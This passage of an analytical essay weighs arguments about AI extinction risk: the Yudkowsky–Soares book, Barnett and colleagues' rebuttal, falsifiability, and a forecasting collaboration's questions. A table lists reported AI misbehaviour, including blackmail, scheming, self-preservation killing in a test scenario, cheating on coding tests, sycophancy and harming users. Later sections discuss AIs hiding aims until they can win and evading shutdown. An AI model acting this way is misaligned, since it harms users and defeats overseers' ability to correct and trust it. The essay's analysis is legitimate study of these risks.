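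The book's online appendix does offer some evidence from existing systems, in six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares think look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues think all six fit a theory of "human drives" better. They explain this in detail only for the Grok case, so most of the table below applies the two general readings to each case.

| Behaviour | Read as alien drives | Read as human drives |
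| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages | Training for helpfulness produced other aims as well | People scheme and blackmail when they feel threatened |
| Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed | An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running | People kill to save themselves |
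| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | It learned to pass tests, which isn't what its makers wanted | Students and employees cheat |
| Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler" | Its makers couldn't predict how it would behave | Hitler was a real person |
| ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update | It learned to win approval rather than to help | People flatter one another |
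| Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | They steered towards something other than the user's good | People manipulate one another and encourage delusions |

The two sides compare the alien theory with different rival views. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, which they attribute to the AI companies. Barnett and colleagues contrast it with the view that AIs pick up human motives, including bad ones.

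To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives each of the three theories a one-third chance. Suppose also that a list like this one has an 80% chance of appearing if AIs have alien drives, 80% if they have human drives and 20% if they are easy to make nice. After seeing the list, the reader should give the first two theories about 44% each and the third about 11%. The alien theory has gained only at the expense of the easy theory. The reader has learned nothing about whether the drives are alien or human, because the list is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1).

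On these numbers, if developers had found no bad behaviour by 2025, the likelihood ratio would have favoured the easy theory over the alien one by 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Anyone who counts the six cases in favour of the book must accept that a clean record would have counted against it. The theory therefore makes at least one early prediction, though it would count for much more if Yudkowsky and Soares had published it with a probability before the cases came to light.

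The human reading has a similar weakness, because almost anything a model trained on human writing does, including seizing power, will resemble something a person has done. Behaviour with no human parallel would be better evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that current models already act strangely when people give them unusual inputs, such as prompts designed to get round their safety training. Barnett and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence about superintelligences, since there is no reason to think they will face inputs chosen to make them misbehave. That may be right, but it leaves Barnett and colleagues with no obvious example of behaviour that would count as alien.

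It is also unclear how reassuring human drives would be. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that a person who became superintelligent could also be dangerous, just by having selfish preferences. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making people more intelligent, should therefore accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. But this depends on which people the AIs resemble, since few would want to give unlimited power to someone who blackmails, cheats and admires Hitler.

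Barnett and colleagues add that the bad behaviour is rare. How reassuring this is depends on the fourth step of the argument. Rare failures are manageable if developers can notice and correct them, but not if a superintelligence needs to try only once.

### Can the end be easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky has defended the lack of early predictions by saying that end points can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. This is sometimes true. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. No one can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour.

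In both examples, though, the confidence comes from earlier tests. Programs like Stockfish have beaten people in a great many games, and physicists have measured half-lives using enormous numbers of atoms. Barnett also objects that the chess comparison relies on the assumptions in dispute, that all the humans can be treated as one player and all the AIs as another, and that the two are in a contest only one can win.

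A good theory of an end point usually implies something about the path to it. A climate forecast for 2100, for example, implies something about average temperatures in 2040, though not about next Tuesday's weather. So the reply shows that it is unfair to demand predictions about every stage of AI progress, but it is still fair to demand those that follow from the theory. Yudkowsky's odds on an Olympiad gold medal were an early prediction, but they concerned how fast AI would improve rather than what it would want.

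### Judging the argument by its premises

Another reply is that the extinction argument is logical, so the lack of direct evidence doesn't refute it. One commenter on the same forum argued that the dangerous behaviour might not appear, or might be trivial to counter, until AI systems are very capable. If so, everyone should expect it to be absent today. The commenter added that people who ask for evidence tend to dismiss it when they get it, saying the researchers set up an artificial situation.

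This is a reasonable defence of arguing from premises, but the premises then have to be very secure. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs four steps, one has to be nearly 99% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold. The analogy with evolution isn't strong enough to support the high confidence expressed in the book's title.

Barnett and colleagues make a good case against the analogy. Evolution can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which hold far less information than its brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like how a brain learns, and that upbringing is therefore a better comparison than evolution. For example, a person raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

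Their comparison is also imperfect, because children bring inherited dispositions to what they learn and AIs don't have the same ones. But the disagreement is partly about how training works now, so researchers can investigate it on existing models. They could train a model to hold some value, place it in situations very different from its training, and measure how often the value still guides its behavior. If the value usually stopped guiding its behavior, that would support the first step of the book's argument.

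The fourth step is harder to test. Barnett and colleagues think there is no sharp line between an AI that is too weak to be dangerous and one that nobody can stop. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't take over the world either. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage and that developers will be able to fix problems as they appear. This is how OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

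Barnett and colleagues' linking premise is that methods that work on weaker AIs will mostly keep working as AIs get stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares's is that at some point these methods will stop working, because an AI that expects to lose has a reason to behave well until it expects to win. These premises imply different things about the next few years. Developers could keep a list of the problems they have fixed and recheck each one in every more capable model. If old fixes kept failing, or held only when the model seemed unaware of being in a test, Barnett and colleagues would have to explain why. If the fixes kept holding, the book's argument would lose some support, though an AI clever enough to hide its aims might produce the same result.

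### Barnett and Kokotajlo on falsifiability

Before the book came out, Matthew Barnett made a similar complaint in an online discussion about MIRI. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of AI killing everyone this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while his own figure was below 20%. He argued that a model good enough to justify such sweeping claims should also produce new predictions about the years beforehand.

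Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked whether Barnett would say the same about him. Barnett said he wouldn't, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that his views were similar to MIRI's but less extreme. If so, the lack of predictions may be due to MIRI's staff rather than the theory.

After the two men talked in person, Kokotajlo took the more general position that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If the theory that AI will kill everyone and the theory that it won't both lead us to expect the same things until it is too late, neither can be tested against the other, and optimists have no more right to complain than pessimists. He thinks someone who finds extinction unlikely should say so and explain why, instead of calling the other theory unfalsifiable as if that made it false.

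Another participant objected that "falsifiable" doesn't normally mean this, since one theory can be falsifiable when its opposite isn't, as with the claims that language models will never plan and that they eventually will. Kokotajlo answered that each failure of an "eventually" claim to come true still counts slightly against it, and that enough failures could come close to refuting it.

The objector used the word to mean Popper's test, which compares one theory with the world, while Kokotajlo used it to mean the likelihood ratio, which compares two theories. The likelihood ratio is more useful for deciding what to believe. Kokotajlo's account implies that optimists should also make early predictions. "We will notice problems and fix them" is as vague as "the AI will turn on us eventually" until somebody specifies which problems, how soon, and what failure would look like.

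But a narrower version of Barnett's complaint still holds. If the theories made the same predictions about everything so far, nothing that has happened can have justified moving from moderate worry to over 80% confidence. A person can become more confident by thinking harder, as a mathematician does, but then the reasoning alone must justify the increase.

Kokotajlo also thought talk of falsifiability is useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers avoid saying anything that could turn out wrong, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. By that standard, he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worry about AI, and he thought he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

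### What a theory loses by allowing everything

Another example with invented numbers shows the disadvantage of not committing to a prediction. Suppose a reader gives the pessimistic theory a 20% chance of being true and the optimistic theory 80%. Developers are about to measure whether serious misbehaviour becomes more common, stays the same or becomes less common in the next generation of models. One pessimist predicts that it will probably become more common. Another says that anything could happen and gives each outcome a probability of one third.

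| Outcome | Optimist's forecast | Committed pessimist's forecast | Reader's belief in the pessimistic theory afterwards | Uncommitted pessimist's forecast | Reader's belief in the pessimistic theory afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More misbehaviour | 20% | 70% | 47% | 33% | 29% |
| No change | 30% | 20% | 14% | 33% | 22% |
| Less misbehaviour | 50% | 10% | 5% | 33% | 14% |

The committed version's credibility more than doubles if misbehaviour rises, and it loses most of its credibility if misbehaviour falls. The uncommitted version's credibility stays between 14% and 29%. Its supporters can truthfully say that their theory was compatible with whatever happened, but for the same reason the outcome gives the theory little support.

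If the optimist had also given each outcome a probability of one third, the reader would have stayed at 20% whatever the developers found. Both sides could still have written articles about how well their theory explained the result.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project, which took place in April and May 2023. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find early predictions on which the two sides differed, a format known as an *adversarial collaboration*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts from the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

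For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, each between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for short-term questions. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes forecasting each. They also asked for an hour's work on each of four more detailed questions.

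They were trying to explain a disagreement about whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of this small change had little to do with the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

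In a survey afterwards, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

The table shows some of the questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Each cell gives the concerned group's median first and the sceptics' second.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Chance of existential catastrophe if "yes" |
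| --- | --- | --- |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Will at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Will top superforecasters be at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% |
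| Will major powers be officially at war with each other for a year? | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their view if the safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind as a sign of strong new evidence, and that each side trusted only its own experts to recognise such evidence. Evidence about economic growth, which people often discuss as a warning sign, would not have changed the median person's view on either side.

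### How much the best question would settle

The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, from the concerned group | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30.3 |
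| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance that METR would find the abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure, Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 1.2 points smaller than the original. Averaging the figures in the table directly gives about 21.7, so the reduction may be closer to one point. Either way, the best question that 22 people found in two months would reduce the disagreement by about 5%.

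Blake and Yael would move closer to agreement if the years passed without METR finding the abilities, because that would reassure Yael a little. If METR did find them, the two would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

Part of the reason is that a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance of ending up at 1% or higher. A very confident person will always expect the next piece of news to change little, whether or not the confidence is justified.

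The forecasts were also rather unstable. The median concerned participant, when asked for a quick answer, put the risk at 37% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The median was 17% when participants spent about an hour on a more detailed version of the question. Nobody knows how well people can predict their own changes of mind, so the 5% figure is uncertain too.

The concerned group and the sceptics agreed on much of what people usually argue about. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within a thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the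 future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450, a disagreement that a short-term test of whether AGI is possible would not settle.

They also started from opposite defaults. The sceptics thought that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, while many in the concerned group thought that survival would require many things to go right. If there are five such things, each independent and with a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is about 3% on the first view and about 97% on the second. Two people can therefore be equally unsure about every step and still reach opposite conclusions, so evidence about one step at a time will reduce their disagreement slowly.

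The lack of agreement isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

### The questions that have been answered

Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but they can be resolved as "yes" earlier. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize Problem. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 appears to meet this condition, although a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the formal ruling.

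The concerned group had given this a median chance of 10% and the sceptics 20%, so the sceptics made the better forecast about AI's abilities, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.81. But neither group had expected the result to change its estimate of extinction risk much. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if AI succeeded and about 24% if it failed, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it succeeded and about 0.10% if it failed. AI's success was therefore almost no help in settling this argument, even though it was very surprising.

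The METR question is still open, and its wording may make it hard to resolve. Avoiding shutdown "in the wild" could mean renting servers from several companies, so that some copies survive when others go offline, or it could mean breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder. A "no" in 2030 will also do little to reassure the concerned group if tests for self-copying have fallen behind the models, as the time-horizon tasks were already doing in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).
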